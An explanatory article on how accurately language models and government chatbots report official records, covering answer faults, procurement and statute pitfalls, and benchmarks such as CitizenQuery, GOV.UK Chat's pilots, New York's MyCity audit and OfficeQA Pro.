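# How faithfully language models report official government records

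## What happens to an official record when a language model answers from it?

An official record is a document or database entry that a public body publishes as authoritative, such as a contract notice, a set of accounts, a statute or a court judgment. Someone who wanted to know what a council had paid a supplier used to have to find the record and read it. Many people now ask a chatbot and read its answer instead. In Britain 54% of adults say they use AI tools, up from 31% a year earlier, and three-quarters of online adults at least sometimes read AI-written search summaries. (The figures come from Ofcom, the communications regulator, by way of GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), a post from the UK's Government Digital Service. They cover AI use of every kind, not just questions about records.)

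A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text which words are likely to follow others. To answer a question, it calculates the odds for the next word or fragment of a word, picks one, and repeats until the answer is complete. It does not look anything up unless someone has connected it to a search engine or a database.

Fluent wording is no sign of accuracy, because grammar and official tone follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, while the value of a particular contract follows no pattern. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking an open model for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to reply only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different wrong dates, each in the requested format. Readers don't seem to account for this, since researchers at UC Irvine (2025) found that people generally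 overestimate how accurate model answers are.

Suppose a council awards a contract for services at £1.2m. It later amends the contract, which brings the total to £1.5m. So far it has paid the supplier £0.9m. A resident asks, "What did the council spend on this contract?"

### Four routes from record to answer

The resident might ask a general chatbot that answers from memory, using only what it retained from training. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a study of AI research tools for lawyers, calls this the "closed-book" setting. A model will probably get the year of a famous case right, but for an obscure case it may give a year that only sounds plausible. The details of a council contract are very obscure. Kalai and colleagues give a lower bound on errors for facts like these, which follow no pattern. After the first stage of training, the share of such facts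 a model gets wrong should be at least the share that appear exactly once in its training text. A contract notice may well appear once or never, and an amendment signed after the training data ends cannot appear at all.

A chatbot with web search first fetches some pages, then writes its answer from them, usually with links. The answer depends heavily on which pages the search finds. For the invented contract, the search could find the council's own notice, but it could just as easily find the supplier's press release or a local news story from before the amendment.

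Some governments run assistants that they confine to official text. The clearest example is GOV.UK Chat, which went live in the British government's app in 2026. According to GDS's *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record from October 2025, the system searches a store of GOV.UK content, gives the relevant passages to one of Anthropic's Claude models, and tells the model to ignore its training data. Each answer links to the pages behind it. Making a model answer from supplied material is called grounding, and the search-then-write design is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. No model can ignore its training data completely, because it learned English from that data. The government's user guide, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), warns that AI tools can "confidently provide false information" and asks people to double-check. GOV.UK Chat covers guidance, so it isn't suited to questions about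 a council contract. Paraguay's ChatDNCP, an experimental chatbot, is better suited to such questions because it covers particular bidding documents and the country's procurement law. It appears in *AI in public procurement* (2026), a survey by the Open Contracting Partnership, a non-profit that promotes open procurement data.

The last route is a query interface to a database. The model turns the question into a database query or a short program, runs it, and reports the result. The figure comes from the database rather than the model, though the model still has to pick the right column and describe what it found. The Dominican Republic's procurement agency has a chatbot that gives the public real-time procurement data, including the history of awarded contracts. In May 2026, Brazil's comptroller general began work on a prototype whose answers users can trace to the underlying datasets (Open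 Knowledge Foundation, *Brazil and OKFN partner to enable citizens to talk to national data*, 2026). This route is new; in October 2025, a speaker from the Open Knowledge Foundation told a conference panel that none of the major open data portals had fully built such a feature.

### Faithful, correct and faulty answers

On any of these routes, the word "spend" in the resident's question is ambiguous. It could mean what the council has paid (£0.9m), what it has now committed to pay (£1.5m), or what it originally agreed to pay (£1.2m). A careful answer would say that the council has paid £0.9m so far on a contract now worth £1.5m, up from £1.2m at award.

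That answer is faithful because it gives what the record contains without changing it, adding to it, or leaving out anything that alters the meaning. Whether it is also correct, meaning true of the world, depends on whether the council filled in the record properly. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) draws the same distinction, defining faithfulness as consistency with a given source, whether or not the source is true, and factuality as agreement with the world, regardless of the source.

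A language model can repeat an official record accurately and still give a wrong answer, because the record itself may be wrong. In September 2022 the US government entered a contract in its procurement database with a ceiling of $8 billion instead of $8 million. Fortune (2025) quotes an explanation that attributes the figure to an apparent clerical error in the original filing. Officials corrected the entry in January 2025, on the 28th according to Fortune and on the 22nd according to *DOGE claimed it saved $8 billion in one contract* (2025), a New York Times analysis published in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald. DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, nonetheless listed the cancelled contract as an $8 billion saving, when actual spending had reached $2.5 million. A chatbot that repeated the database entry before the correction would have reported the record faithfully but overstated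 the contract's ceiling by a factor of a thousand.

Answers can fail to be faithful in several ways. All four replies below are to the resident's question.

| Fault | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Misstatement | "The council has paid £1.5m on this contract." | It contradicts the record, which has £0.9m paid. |
| Omission | "The council awarded this contract at £1.2m." | It is true, but without the amendment and the payments the resident comes away with the wrong sum. |
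| Invention | "The council has paid £0.9m, including a £60,000 bonus for early completion." | No record contains a bonus. |
| Misgrounded answer | "The council has paid £0.9m," with a link to the award notice. | The source is real and the figure is right, but the award notice predates every payment and cannot support it. |

The misgrounded answer is a problem even though the resident ends up with the right number, because the link is there to let people check the answer and it leads to a page with a different figure. Magesh and colleagues regard a real citation attached to a claim it doesn't support as potentially more dangerous than a fabricated one, because the reader has to open the source and understand it to notice the problem.

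### Why official records are hard to paraphrase

The problem with the invented contract arises before the model paraphrases anything, because all three figures are official. Many governments publish procurement data in a common format, the Open Contracting Data Standard. The standard's guidance, the Open Contracting Partnership's *Awards and contracts*, treats the award and the contract as separate entries. When the parties amend the contract, the publisher updates the contract entry and leaves the award entry unchanged. The £1.2m award figure therefore correctly stays in the database permanently, alongside £1.5m.

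Each change also goes out as a new file. In an example from Open Contracting Partnership's *Updates and amendments*, a buyer publishes a tender worth $1,000, republishes it with a longer description and the same value, and then publishes it a third time at $2,000. Someone who opens either of the earlier files finds $1,000 and no sign that the value later changed. The record of a British contract is split among even more documents. Guidance from GCA, a government purchasing body, lists separate notices for the award, contract details, payments, performance, termination and changes.

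Readers usually want the version of a record in force, or the latest revision of a figure, for the date in question. Developers tell models how to choose it. *Muted Distillation* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, includes the instructions for an agent that searches US Treasury records. The agent must use the most recent revision unless the question names a date or document, and must not rely on the first matching value.

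Statutes have the same problem, with higher stakes. The National Archives aims to work each new amendment into the text on legislation.gov.uk within three months of the amendment taking effect, according to the site's help page, *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. Until then, a message above the provision lists the outstanding changes. Some older secondary legislation (rules made under an Act) has yet to be brought up to date at all. A copy of the *Procurement Act 2023* (2023) generated in July 2024 labels section 75 "prospective", because the section did not come into force until February 2025. A program that extracts text may drop this label, and a reader then has no way to tell pending law from law in force.

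The meaning of Section 75 also depends heavily on small words. It requires a public body to publish a notice before it modifies a contract. No notice is needed if the modification changes the contract's value by 10% or less for goods and services, or 15% or less for works, or if it changes the contract's length by 10% or less. But a modification that transfers the contract in a corporate restructuring requires a notice whatever the percentages. The section does not apply to defence contracts or to contracts awarded by private utilities.

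The invented contract grew by 25%, so barring an exemption the council needed a notice. "Changes above 10% require a notice" would be a fair summary for that case, but it would be wrong for a building contract that grew by 12% or for a defence contract at any percentage. It also omits a rule about splitting. Two increases of £0.1m to the original £1.2m would each stay under 10%, but if the council considers that it could reasonably have made them together, the second one needs a notice. A model that leaves out the word "unless", or a subsection that seems minor, misstates the law.

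Definitions cause problems that are harder to notice. Open Contracting Partnership concedes that its own standard is unclear about exactly what "award" means, and "paid" is no simpler to define. UK Government's *A Complete Guide to New Legislative Requirements under the Procurement Act 2023* (2026) explains a new duty on many public bodies to publish payments above £30,000 under contracts whose procurement began on or after 1 April 2026. The threshold includes VAT, but the published figure excludes it. Public bodies don't have to add smaller payments together, so a supplier who receives £20,000 a month may never appear. If the £0.9m in the invented record were a sum of published payments, the council could have paid more than that without breaking any rules.

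Adding up records can also give too high a total. The data standard's guidance gives the example of a £1.2m contract that a department pays through four purchase orders of £300,000 each. If the publisher lists the orders as contracts too, the total comes to £2.4m.

Units and the physical state of the page can also cause errors. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a test built on decades of US Treasury Bulletins, reproduces a customs table from March 1941 in thousands of dollars and a debt table from March 1980 in millions. Open Contracting Partnership notes that much procurement information is still held in PDFs. If a PDF is a scan, software has to convert the image into text before a model can use it. If the conversion drops a decimal point, £1.5m becomes £15m, and if it drops a table's heading, the unit is lost too. The model can then misreport the record even when it is faithful to the text it received.

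### What an error rate depends on

Anyone who quotes an error rate for such answers should be able to say where the model got its answers, what questions it was asked and how the answers were scored. The source matters because a model answering from memory is, for this purpose, a different system from the same model reading the council's notice. Magesh and colleagues tested both legal products that search a document collection and GPT-4 without such access, and report the results separately.

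Questions vary just as much. *OfficeQA Pro* has 133 of them, and 62% call for analysis beyond basic arithmetic, such as fitting a regression line. People using GOV.UK Chat in its first weeks asked most about tax, driving and transport, and benefits. A model's performance on the Treasury questions would be a poor guide to its performance on driving licences, and vice versa. Test-setters also include false premises on purpose, as in about one in nine of the legal questions. That is reasonable in a stress test, but a council's website would probably get a different mix.

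The scoring rule is the easiest of the three to overlook, because many studies report "hallucinations" without a shared definition of the word. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, defines "extrinsic" hallucination as any added content that cannot be verified from the source, even if it is true. Kalai and colleagues use the same term for content that contradicts the training data or reality. If the council really had paid a bonus and recorded it in another document, the third answer in the table would be an extrinsic hallucination under the survey's definition but not under Kalai and colleagues'. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that what a benchmark measures depends on the definition its makers chose.

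The number of errors among the four answers in the table depends on the rule used to count them. Magesh and colleagues mention an executive at Thomson Reuters, the legal publisher, who appeared to reserve "hallucination" for made-up cases, statutes and regulations. By that rule, none of the four is a hallucination. Magesh and colleagues count any answer that is incorrect or misgrounded, which includes three of the four. The answer with the omission probably doesn't count, since they treat a partial answer as correct if what it contains is true. A rule that also penalised missing amendments would count all four. An examiner whose answer key took "spend" to mean the value of the contract would mark £1.5m right and £0.9m wrong.

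## How often do chatbots get public rules and services wrong?

The best measurements of what chatbots tell the public cover government guidance, the pages that explain how to claim a benefit, renew a passport or pay a tax. Guidance is simpler than most official records because editors have already put the law into plain English and a topic usually has one current page. With a contract, a chatbot may have to choose between an award notice and a later amendment. A system that does well on guidance may therefore still do badly on contracts or accounts. An answer can also be faithful to a guidance page but wrong about the law if the page oversimplifies the statute.

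Chatbots at three US agencies, which deal with tax, social security and public health, have already handled more than 70 million interactions, according to *CIVI* (2026), a benchmark of questions about government. The paper also points out that earlier tests report only overall accuracy, without breaking down the failures. Most of the figures from Britain and New York also lack this breakdown.

### Eleven models answering from memory

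*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models know gov.uk, the British government's website. The team, mainly from the Open Data Institute (a London non-profit) and NASA, copied 2,781 pages of the site. They had a language model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, write questions that a member of the public might ask about each page and answer them from the page's text alone. They modelled the wording on posts from public forums, mainly Reddit, so that the questions would sound natural. The dataset, CitizenQuery-UK, contains 22,066 pairs of questions and reference answers. Each question has an imaginary asker with details such as age, region and income.

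The researchers then put the questions to 11 models without letting them search or consult documents. Seven models answered 7,355 questions each. The four ChatGPT models answered a sample of 500 because the team had limited access to them.

Some answers were badly wrong. In examples from the Open Data Institute, Llama 3.1 8B claimed that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order, which could send a parent to court unnecessarily. Qwen3 32B wrongly told a pregnant woman that the Sure Start Maternity Grant is available in Scotland. The same model gave a small charity the standard Self Assessment deadline without asking about its legal form, which determines which return it must file and when. GPT-OSS-20B said that someone raising an orphaned child could get Guardian's Allowance only as the guardian of a child who had died.

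The researchers scored replies claim by claim, because a reply can be right in some places and wrong in others. A small language model splits each reply into separate claims. For example, "You can get a provisional licence at 15 years and 9 months, but you can't drive a car on the road until you're 17" becomes two claims, one for each age. The same model splits the reference answer into facts. A judge model then checks each claim separately and marks it as supported if the reference facts back it up.

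Suppose the reference answer contains K facts and the chatbot's reply makes C claims, of which the judge marks S as supported. The score, called F1@K, works like this:

- Precision = S / C, the share of the chatbot's claims that the reference supports.
- Recall = S / K, capped at 1 when S is larger than K.
- F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high.

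The table gives the zero-shot results, in which the models saw no example answers first. "Extra claims" is the average of C minus K.

| Model | Mean F1@K | Median | Standard deviation | Extra claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 16.6 | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 6.7 | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 8.4 | 0.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 6.6 | 0.0% |
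| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 5.4 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 14.2 | 0.2% |
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 14.0 | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 11.8 | 0.2% |
| ChatGPT 4.1 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 7.5 | 0.6% |
| ChatGPT 4o | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.32 | 8.5 | 0.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 5.7 | 1.4% |

For someone asking a single question, the spread of scores matters more than the mean. ChatGPT 5.2 has a median score of 0.96, and the middle half of its scores spans only 0.10, so at least three-quarters of its answers scored above 0.85. Its mean is 0.81, which implies that the worst quarter must have averaged below 0.5. Users cannot easily tell whether the answer they received is one of the accurate ones or one of the poor ones.

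The models almost never declined to answer. The table may overstate even these low refusal rates, because the software that detects refusals wrongly flags about one in 150 valid answers.

### What a score of 0.87 means

The 0.87 score combines precision and recall, so it doesn't mean "87% correct". Suppose a reference answer has 8 facts and a reply with full recall makes 25 claims, which is about the surplus that Claude 4.5 Haiku averaged. To score 0.87, the reply needs a precision of about 0.77, because 2 × 0.77 / 1.77 is 0.87. That requires the judge to mark about 19 of the 25 claims as supported by just 8 facts.

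That is possible only because several claims can match the same fact. If each fact could support only one claim, at most 8 of the 25 claims would count, and the score could not exceed 0.48. Under that stricter rule, a reply with Haiku's average surplus could reach 0.87 only if the reference answer contained more than 50 facts. The reference answers average about 500 characters, or about 80 words, which is far too short to hold that many.

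Recall can hide omissions because the same fact can count more than once. For example, a benefit might have 8 reference facts, 3 about how to apply and 5 about who qualifies and by when. A chatbot makes 10 claims about it. Eight of them restate the 3 facts about applying in different ways, and none mentions eligibility or the deadline. S and K are both 8, so recall is 1. Precision is 0.8 and the score is 0.89, higher than any mean in the table, even though the reply leaves out most of what the person needed.

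Majithia and colleagues chose F1@K partly to stop a model from inflating its score by repeating one correct fact. The formula alone can't prevent this, because each supported repeat raises precision and counts towards recall. The step that splits answers into claims has to remove the repeats, and human checkers did find that the listed claims rarely overlapped. But if the claims are distinct, it is hard to see how 19 of them could follow from 8 facts, so the judge is probably accepting some claims that the facts don't support.

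In other cases the score is too harsh. A true claim that is missing from the reference answer counts as unsupported, just as a false one does, so a reply loses precision for adding a correct phone number. A score of 0.87 therefore doesn't mean that 13% of the content is wrong, and the share of answers containing a misstatement can't be calculated from the score.

The reference answers also have problems. Three people reviewed 100 of the 22,066 pairs twice, and the team adjusted the generation prompts after feedback. One pair printed in the paper concerns an imaginary employer, under 18, who owes an employee a tax refund and can't afford to pay it. The reference answer says the money typically arrives within 3 weeks, "but it can take up to 10 days" if the employer gives bank details, even though 10 days is shorter than 3 weeks. A chatbot that explained the timing clearly could lose marks for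 disagreeing with this answer. Any reference answer will also go out of date when gov.uk changes the page.

The model that scored the answers, Llama 3.1 8B, is small and was also one of the 11 models tested. It came third, ahead of every ChatGPT model, and the researchers acknowledge that it may score its own answers too highly. They compared a sample of 100 outputs from the scoring process with human judgments and describe the differences as minor, but they don't give an agreement rate. Gaps of a few hundredths between models are therefore weak evidence that one is better than another.

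The evidence that brevity lowers accuracy is also weak. The Open Data Institute reports that accuracy fell when researchers pushed models to be more concise, which they did by first showing each model three sample answers. Six models then wrote shorter replies, and the mean score fell for five of those six, by about 0.01 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 0.05 for Llama 3.1 8B. But sample answers change more than length, and some of the drop could come from the scoring formula, because a shorter reply has fewer chances to reach the cap on recall.

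The benchmark shows that models reproduce a lot of the content on gov.uk from memory, and that a minority of their answers score very badly. It doesn't cover chatbots that search the web or models released since early 2026.

Human markers have found similar mistakes in consumer chatbots. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, and its staff marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But some gave outdated figures as current, and several presented a rule from one part of the UK as UK-wide, much as Qwen3 did with the maternity grant. Some answers also changed from one day to the next. A benchmark that asks each question once would miss these changes.

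### GOV.UK Chat's 90%

GOV.UK Chat searches official guidance before it writes, so it should be more accurate than a model working from memory. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions, and staff scored 1,084 pairs of questions and answers. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks inside the GOV.UK app, and staff reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions within the chatbot's scope.

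Accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. The Government Digital Service credits both its data scientists and better underlying models, but doesn't say how much each contributed. If the 90% figure is based on the 1,338 answers from the app, its margin of sampling error is less than two percentage points either way. The definition of "accurate" is a much bigger source of uncertainty.

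Subject experts and automated tools rated an answer accurate only if it met all the standards of published gov.uk content. Answers often failed because they addressed only part of a question, so the results don't show that one answer in ten is false. CitizenQuery's score might not penalize such omissions.

According to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the chatbot deliberately gives a partial answer when gov.uk has no complete one, and the team prefers a reply that acknowledges this limit to a misleading one. An openly partial answer does little harm, but one that leaves out a condition without saying so can cost someone money. If both count as inaccurate, the 90% accuracy figure doesn't show how often the more harmful kind occurs. The figure also excludes the 12% of in-scope questions that received no answer.

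The Government Digital Service (GDS) also says that GOV.UK Chat scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on questions about government, but it doesn't name the assistants or give their scores. In its October 2025 transparency record, GDS says that the test questions and ideal answers aren't public, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison.

User ratings are a poor substitute for accuracy scores. Nearly 70% of users called the 2023 prototype useful, even though early testing showed that its accuracy needed work. In the app pilot's survey, which had 45 responses, 73% found the chatbot useful. People usually ask a chatbot about a rule because they don't know it, so they can't easily notice a wrong answer.

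The app began offering GOV.UK Chat without publicity on 26 March 2026 and officially launched it on 14 May. By then more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and GDS reported "the same level of performance" as in the recent pilot. At 90% accuracy, 15,000 questions would produce up to about 1,500 inaccurate or incomplete answers. The app had 563,000 registered users at launch, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, so the number of such answers has probably grown a lot since.

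As of December 2026, the 90% from March appears to be the latest public accuracy figure, but it may not describe the current system. The October record lists Claude Sonnet 4 as the model for the app test, and the team built GOV.UK Chat so it could switch to newer models as they came out.

### A tax group's test

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance for the British public, tried GOV.UK Chat in the month it officially launched. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports mixed results on a series of common tax questions. When asked whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest needed to file a tax return, the chatbot correctly said that this was below the £10,000 threshold for savings income. It added that other circumstances might still require a return, and explained the other ways the tax office collects the tax.

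Another question was whether a person who gives a house to their sister owes capital gains tax. The chatbot said no. But the rules generally treat such a gift as a disposal at market value, so the giver may owe tax on the increase in the house's value despite receiving no money. Someone who relied on the answer could give the house away without expecting to owe tax.

The third example is less clear-cut. LITRG posed as someone with a £33,000 pension and asked whether they had to repay the money they had received for heating. The chatbot began, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." That is right if the pension is the person's only income. But people have to repay the money if their total taxable income is over £35,000, so a little over £2,000 from savings or a part-time job would change the answer. Further down, the chatbot suggested checking total income and linked to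 the right guidance.

A completeness check might pass that reply because it contains the condition, and a claim-by-claim score would give credit for the later sentences. But the pensioner had asked a yes-or-no question, and a person who stops reading after "No" comes away with the wrong idea. Accuracy scores for whole answers don't account for people who stop early.

LITRG found lower accuracy on tax than the government's overall figure of 90%, but it doesn't publish its questions, how many it asked or a score. It acknowledges that its sample was much smaller and covered only tax. Both findings can be right, because an average of 90% across all topics could include lower accuracy on tax. Accuracy on tax is important because it is among the subjects users ask about most. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) notes that the system doesn't draw on the manuals in which HMRC, the tax authority,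 sets out its rules in detail. The material supplied to the chatbot may therefore not fully answer some tax questions.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

An earlier government chatbot, New York City's MyCity, had a much worse record. The city launched it in September 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules, and the newsrooms The Markup and THE CITY tested it the following year. As The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts, the chatbot said that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that landlords could discriminate against tenants who pay with Section 8 vouchers, a federal housing subsidy. It also told shops they could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids, and failed to give the correct minimum wage. Reporters look for failures, so their tests don't yield an error rate, but these were the kind of everyday rules the city had built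 the chatbot to explain.

An operator can change a chatbot's answers much faster than anyone can publish a test of them. The city kept its chatbot running. Officials relabelled it "a beta product" and told people not to treat its replies as legal advice, but it went on encouraging illegal behaviour (THE CITY, 2024). They later improved some answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions it would take. Something similar seems to have happened to the US government's America.gov chatbot, which launched on 29 September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), it at first contradicted some of the president's false claims, then stopped answering certain political questions within about two days.

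MyCity is also a rare case in which an outside auditor checked a government's own accuracy figure. The city's technology office claimed that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate week after week. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the office had divided by a count of recorded prompts instead of by all the questions people asked. The correct division gave an accuracy of between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. Those figures may still be too high, because the office didn't count answers it had labelled "Room for Improvement".

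The New York City Comptroller and the technology office disagreed about user feedback in the same way. In July and August 2025, users asked more than 2,200 questions but left only 70 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, 50 of them negative. The Comptroller reported 71% dissatisfaction. The technology office put negative feedback at around 2.25%, which is roughly 50 divided by the total number of questions. Neither figure measures accuracy, because most users who get a wrong answer don't leave a rating, and annoyed users are probably more likely to leave one.

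The auditors also asked the chatbot the same question about business rubbish disposal twice. It first said it had no information, then gave a detailed answer. Reordering a few words in a question about summer camps turned an unhelpful reply into a full one, and writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the result. The city's weekly report for August had recorded no inconsistent responses.

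GOV.UK Chat's 90% falls within the range the auditors calculated for MyCity, but this doesn't show that the two chatbots are equally good, because their answers were marked differently. British assessors failed answers just for being incomplete, while New York's figure came from the office's own marking and excluded doubtful answers.

In January 2026 New York's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the city's chatbot "functionally unusable" and said that cutting it could save money. The Markup reported that the city had taken it down by 4 February, and City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) confirmed in July that it was gone.

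## How often are answers about budgets and public accounts wrong?

The answer to a question about public accounts is usually a number, which makes it easier to mark than an answer about guidance. The assessors of GOV.UK Chat had to judge whether an answer was complete, whereas someone checking an answer about customs revenue in 1940 only has to compare two figures. Finding the right figure is harder, though, because it may be in one of thousands of similar tables, the scan may be poor, and a later edition may have replaced it.

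Much of the evidence comes from Databricks, an American company that sells software for storing and analysing data. Its OfficeQA benchmarks test language models on questions about the US Treasury's published accounts. These are questions an analyst would ask, and most are far harder than "How much did the government spend on X?", so the error rates don't apply directly to the questions citizens ask.

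### The Treasury Bulletin test

*OfficeQA Pro* uses the Treasury Bulletin, which was published monthly from 1939 to 1982 and has been quarterly since. The archive has 89,000 pages and more than 26 million numbers. Everything before 1996 is a scan of a printed page. Many of the files also had a hidden text layer, which the researchers removed so that the models had to work from the page itself.

One of the 133 questions asks for the slope and intercept of a regression line through federal income tax receipts for 1929 to 1942. Another asks how much defence spending differed between 1940 and 1953 after adjusting for inflation. To answer the second question, a model has to add up 24 monthly figures and find a price index online.

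A program marks the answers by calculating how far each one is from the correct figure:

error (%) = |answer − correct figure| ÷ correct figure × 100

The headline scores allow no error. If the correct figure is $543 million, an answer of $543.1 million counts as wrong, even though it is off by less than 0.02%.

In March 2026 the researchers reported results for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, then the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All three scored below 5% from memory and below 12% with web search. The researchers then gave each model the whole archive and ran it as an agent that could search files, run code and take many steps before answering. The average score rose to 34.1%.

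The score from memory is low largely because the researchers removed the questions that two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, could answer without looking anything up. They found a surprising number of these. Some models could give the average forward interest rate implied by Treasury bonds in December 1995, to the nearest hundredth. The score of "under 5%" covers only the remaining questions, so it is a poor measure of how much of the public accounts a model remembers.

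In the web search test, each model had to search and answer in a single reply of limited length. Claude Opus 4.6 ran out of room before answering about 80% of the questions, which is a failure but doesn't mislead anyone. GPT-5.4 ran out of room on only 2% and still scored just 11.3%, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on a chatbot with web search. Many of the wrong answers used plausible figures from the wrong source, or figures for a closely related quantity.

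Some of these wrong figures are very close to the right one. When the researchers accepted any answer within 5% of the correct figure, the scores of models answering from memory rose to between 17% and 24%. On a question about the federal debt ratio, models used numbers from the White House budget office instead of the Treasury Bulletin, applied the wrong definition of debt, and were off by about 0.5%. That might be close enough for a conversation about the size of the debt, but it still misstates the record, and readers would have to open the Bulletin to notice.

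### Search errors and reading errors

An agent that gets a figure wrong may have failed to find the right page, or found it and misread it. To separate the two, the researchers ran the agents again with only the pages needed for each question. They also ran both versions of the test with text that Databricks' software had extracted from the scans. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Agent | Whole archive, PDFs | Whole archive, extracted text | Right pages, PDFs | Right pages, extracted text |
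|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 54.1% | 60.9% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.1% | 56.4% | 54.9% | 65.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 18.1% | 29.3% | 39.1% | 46.6% |
| Average | 34.1% | 46.6% | 51.6% | 59.6% |

On average, giving models the right pages added about 17 points, and giving them extracted text added about 12, so search was the bigger problem overall. For GPT-5.4, the two problems were about equal, with extracted text helping slightly more than the right pages. Applying both fixes added about 26 points on average, slightly less than the sum of the separate gains, because some questions needed only one fix.

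Even when given the right pages in readable form, the agents got about 40% of the questions wrong. Most of these errors came from rounding too early or from using the wrong formula on the harder statistical questions. Others came from taking a value from the wrong row or column. A few were unavoidable because the extracted text left out charts the questions asked about.

An ordinary question, such as how much the government collected in customs duties in one year, doesn't require a regression line. Most of the formula errors would therefore disappear, but the search and reading errors would remain because the model still has to find the table and read the number.

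Reading errors are hard to eliminate. Databricks' software misread two monthly spending figures, for July 1941 and May 1942, in one table from the February 1950 Bulletin. Extraction can also shift a row or drop a subheading. *OfficeQA Pro* reports a failure rate of 40–50% from such errors for agents that worked from the original PDFs. Using extracted text gained only 12 points, which is hard to explain unless the software left many of the errors in place. Models that read the right pages directly also did worse on documents from the 1930s to the 1970s than on later ones, by about 15% for GPT-5.4 and about 5% for the other two models.

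The extra steps an agent can take seem to matter less once it has the right pages. With those pages as extracted text, GPT-5.4 scored 65.4% both as an agent and in a single reply. Gemini scored about ten points higher in a single reply than as an agent.

People find these questions hard too. The researchers gave 30 questions, drawn from a larger set that includes easier ones, to three annotators who had helped write other parts of the benchmark. Given the whole archive, the annotators got 34.6% right, taking about half an hour per question, while the agents averaged 50.0%. When given the right pages, the annotators got 51.1% and the agents 71.1%.

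When the annotators had the right pages, their most common mistake was to pick a neighbouring figure, such as total public debt securities instead of total interest-bearing public debt. They also gave answers in the wrong units and made typing errors, such as 0.8525 for 0.88525, which the agents never did. A resident who distrusts a chatbot and goes to the accounts could easily pick the wrong figure too. But the sample was small, with three people and 30 questions, and an experienced Treasury analyst would probably do better.

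### Newer models and an older archive

Scores have risen since March. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on tests the company ran before releasing a new model in September, gives OfficeQA Pro scores of 69.0% for Claude Fable 5.1, 67.1% for Claude Mythos 5 and 66.9% for Claude Opus 5.

Anthropic gave its models extracted text, so 69.0% should be compared with 56.4%, the best March score in the table with the whole archive in that form, and not with the 48.1% that the best agent scored on the original PDFs in March. The gain is therefore closer to 13 points than to 21. Anthropic warns that the scores depend heavily on the set-up. Claude Fable 5 scored 57.9% when Databricks tested it with the documents as images, while Mythos 5, which appears to be the same model with fewer safeguards, scored nine points higher on text. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5 differ by only two or three questions out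 of 133, and a change of set-up could easily produce that gap.

A model could also improve on the Treasury Bulletins without getting better at public accounts in general. To test for this, Databricks built a second benchmark on a different archive, the US government's Accounts of Receipts and Expenditures. *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2* describes 90 questions on about 120,000 pages covering 1793 to 2024. An AI system drafted the questions, other AI agents tried to solve them, and people reviewed the questions that passed this step. Each question draws on an average of 6.7 documents, compared with about two in the first benchmark.

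The early volumes have their own difficulties, such as the long s, which makes "Treasury" look like "Treafury" to a careless reader. One of the easier questions is what John Jay earned as Chief Justice in the second half of 1793. The page lists four payments to Jay, with "do." (ditto) for repeated words, and only the July and November payments count.

Databricks gives two average scores, covering different sets of models, for agents using the software that the model makers supply. The average was 37.5% for four strong models (Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol). It was 26.0% for a set of five that seems to include cheaper models such as Claude Sonnet 5, which scored 15.6%.

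The same models did better in Genie, Databricks' own product for answering questions about company data. The four strong models gained 15.3 points, reaching 52.8%, and the set of five gained 24.0 points. Databricks mentions the 24-point gain shortly after the four models' 37.5% average, so a reader could mistakenly add the two and get 61.5%, which is higher than any Genie set-up scored. A chatbot summarising the page could make the same mistake, even though both figures are correct.

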